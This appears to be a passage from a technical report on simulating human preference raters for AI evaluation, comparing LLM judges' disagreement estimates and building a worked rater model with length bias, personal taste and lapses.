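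In 95 percent of comparisons across all five datasets, asking a model to estimate disagreement as a percentage gave a higher correlation than sampling ten answers and counting them. AlpacaFarm's annotators relied on sampling. A simulator might do better by asking a model how people would split and then drawing labels at random in that proportion.

Models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, were especially bad at this. On the items that divided people most, they beat ordinary chat models in only 18 percent of comparisons. Ni and colleagues read a sample of the reasoning for the classification tasks and found that it was usually based on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines the same way. The experiments used DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models derived from it, so newer reasoning models might behave differently.

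Written reasoning can also remove the variation that sampling would otherwise pick up. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, examined the probabilities that judges assign to each possible verdict. When GPT-4o compared two MT-Bench responses, the standard deviation of its verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.114 if it answered directly and 0.012 if it explained itself first. Once the model has argued for one response, its verdict is nearly certain, so raising the temperature only when it gives the verdict would change little.

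Those probabilities do contain some information about human votes. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o score each response separately, without an explanation, and compared its preferences with the average human vote. The mean squared error was 0.097 when they used the whole distribution of scores and 0.145 when they used only the most probable score. But this error depends mostly on whether the judge picks the right winner, so the improvement doesn't show that the judge can tell which pairs people disagree on.

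MT-Bench isn't well suited to testing whether a judge predicts human disagreement. It has 3,355 human judgments of 1,814 comparisons, an average of fewer than two each, and many comparisons are unanimous only because one person voted. With votes this sparse, even a judge that predicted disagreement very well would show a weak correlation.

### A worked rater model

The pieces fit together in a fairly simple model. For a rater comparing responses A and B, let

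log-odds of preferring A = g + (b + t) · x

Here g is the true quality gap, positive if A is better. The feature x is +1 if A is the longer response and −1 if B is. The shared bias b applies to every rater, while the taste t belongs to one person. Tastes average zero across raters, so b contains whatever they have in common. Lapses come last. With probability ℓ the rater stops paying attention and answers at random:

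P(A) = ℓ/2 + (1 − ℓ) / (1 + exp(−log-odds))

Maya and Tom are two made-up raters. They share a bias of 0.5 toward longer answers, which on its own would make them choose the longer of two equally good responses 62 percent of the time. Maya likes detail (t = 1) and Tom likes brevity (t = −1). Each lapses 10 percent of the time, which gives a flip rate of 5 percent. They judge two pairs of responses, and in both, A is better but B is longer. The quality gap is 3 for the clear pair and 0.2 for the close one.

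For Maya on the close pair, the log-odds are 0.2 − (0.5 + 1) = −1.3. That gives a 21 percent chance of choosing A, or 24 percent after lapses. To produce a label, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and records A if the number is below 0.24. The table shows two labels for each case, as if each rater had seen each pair twice:

| Pair | Rater | Log-odds | Chance of choosing A | Random draws | Labels |
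| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | Maya | 1.5 | 79% | 0.31, 0.62 | A, A |
| Clear | Tom | 3.5 | 92% | 0.55, 0.08 | A, A |
| Close | Maya | −1.3 | 24% | 0.47, 0.12 | B, A |
| Close | Tom | 0.7 | 65% | 0.33, 0.60 | A, A |

If Maya and Tom judged each pair many times, they would agree with each other on the clear pair 74 percent of the time and with their own earlier choices 76 percent of the time, so their tastes hardly matter there. On the close pair, they would agree with their own earlier choices 59 percent of the time but with each other only 42 percent of the time, which is less than the 50 percent expected if both tossed coins.

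Uniform flips at a rate of 30 percent would give Maya and Tom the same average agreement, 58 percent. But each would then choose A 70 percent of the time on both pairs, so the two raters would be indistinguishable.

The shared bias can change which response most raters favor, which uniform flips below 50 percent can never do. In a large crowd split equally between raters like Maya and raters like Tom, 45 percent would choose A on the close pair, so a big enough panel would almost certainly vote for the worse response. Without the shared bias, 54 percent would choose A and the panel would get it right.

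This model is much simpler than real raters. They care about more than length, and their bias toward long answers probably fades once an answer gets tedious. Each extra feature means estimating another shared bias and another individual preference for each rater, which soon takes more data than most projects collect.

### Human data needed for each term

Each part of the model needs a different kind of human label:

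| Term | Data that would identify it |
| --- | --- |
| Quality gap, g | Several raters per pair, plus a measure of quality that doesn't depend on them |
| Shared bias, b | Pairs of equal quality that differ in length, such as a response and a padded copy |
| Personal taste, t | Rater identities, and many pairs per rater on which the feature varies |
| Lapse rate, ℓ | Very clear pairs, and repeated questions |

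The quality gap and the shared bias are the hardest terms to separate, because preference labels can only be used to estimate their sum. Collecting more labels makes that estimate more precise but doesn't separate the two. AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers preferred the longer response 62 percent of the time. This would correspond to a shared bias of about 0.5 if longer responses were no better on average, but some were probably longer because they contained more useful information. Factual questions with known answers would help separate the two terms, as would pairs in which one response is the other with added sentences that contain no information.

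Estimating one rater's taste takes many labels from that rater. Even if the quality gaps were known exactly, 50 labels on close pairs would give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.3. With 20 labels the standard error is 0.5, and a taste as strong as Maya's is barely distinguishable from none. Most raters contribute too few labels for a separate estimate, so it makes sense to pull each rater's estimate toward the average, as Raj did with PRISM.

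The lapse rate takes fewer labels to estimate. On a pair so clear that no attentive rater would miss it, the error rate is half the lapse rate. About 500 labels on such pairs, spread over all raters, would be enough to estimate a 5 percent error rate to within about 2 points. If the pairs are less clear than that, the estimate will count some differences in taste as lapses.

MultiPref already provides part of what is needed, since it has four labels per pair and identifies the annotators.

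### Checks on held-out labels

A model with this many terms can fit its training data well and still simulate people badly, so the checks must use labels held out of the fit. All labels for one pair should go in either the training set or the test set, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Otherwise the simulator could learn how raters divided on a test pair from other votes on that pair. Holding out a few raters entirely would test whether the simulated range of tastes extends to new people.

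The comparison between simulated and human labels should cover at least these four things:

- **Vote distributions.** With four raters per pair, how many pairs split 4–0, 3–1 and 2–2, and are they the same pairs?
- **Agreement between particular raters.** Do the raters who often agree in the human data also agree in the simulation?
- **Repeat consistency.** How often does a rater give the same answer twice, on clear pairs and on close ones?
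- **Direction of bias.** How often does the longer response win, or the one with a list, when quality is about equal?

The stricter variant of the test by Omar and colleagues could serve as an additional check, since a simulator can also fail it by making the panel too consistent. But the test needs a lot of data. In their classification simulations, an annotator exactly as noisy as the humans passed only 36 percent of the time with 200 items and 52 percent with 300, so a failure on a few hundred pairs would be weak evidence against a simulator. Like other measures of agreement, the test also can't detect shared errors, which only the comparison on pairs of known quality can reveal.
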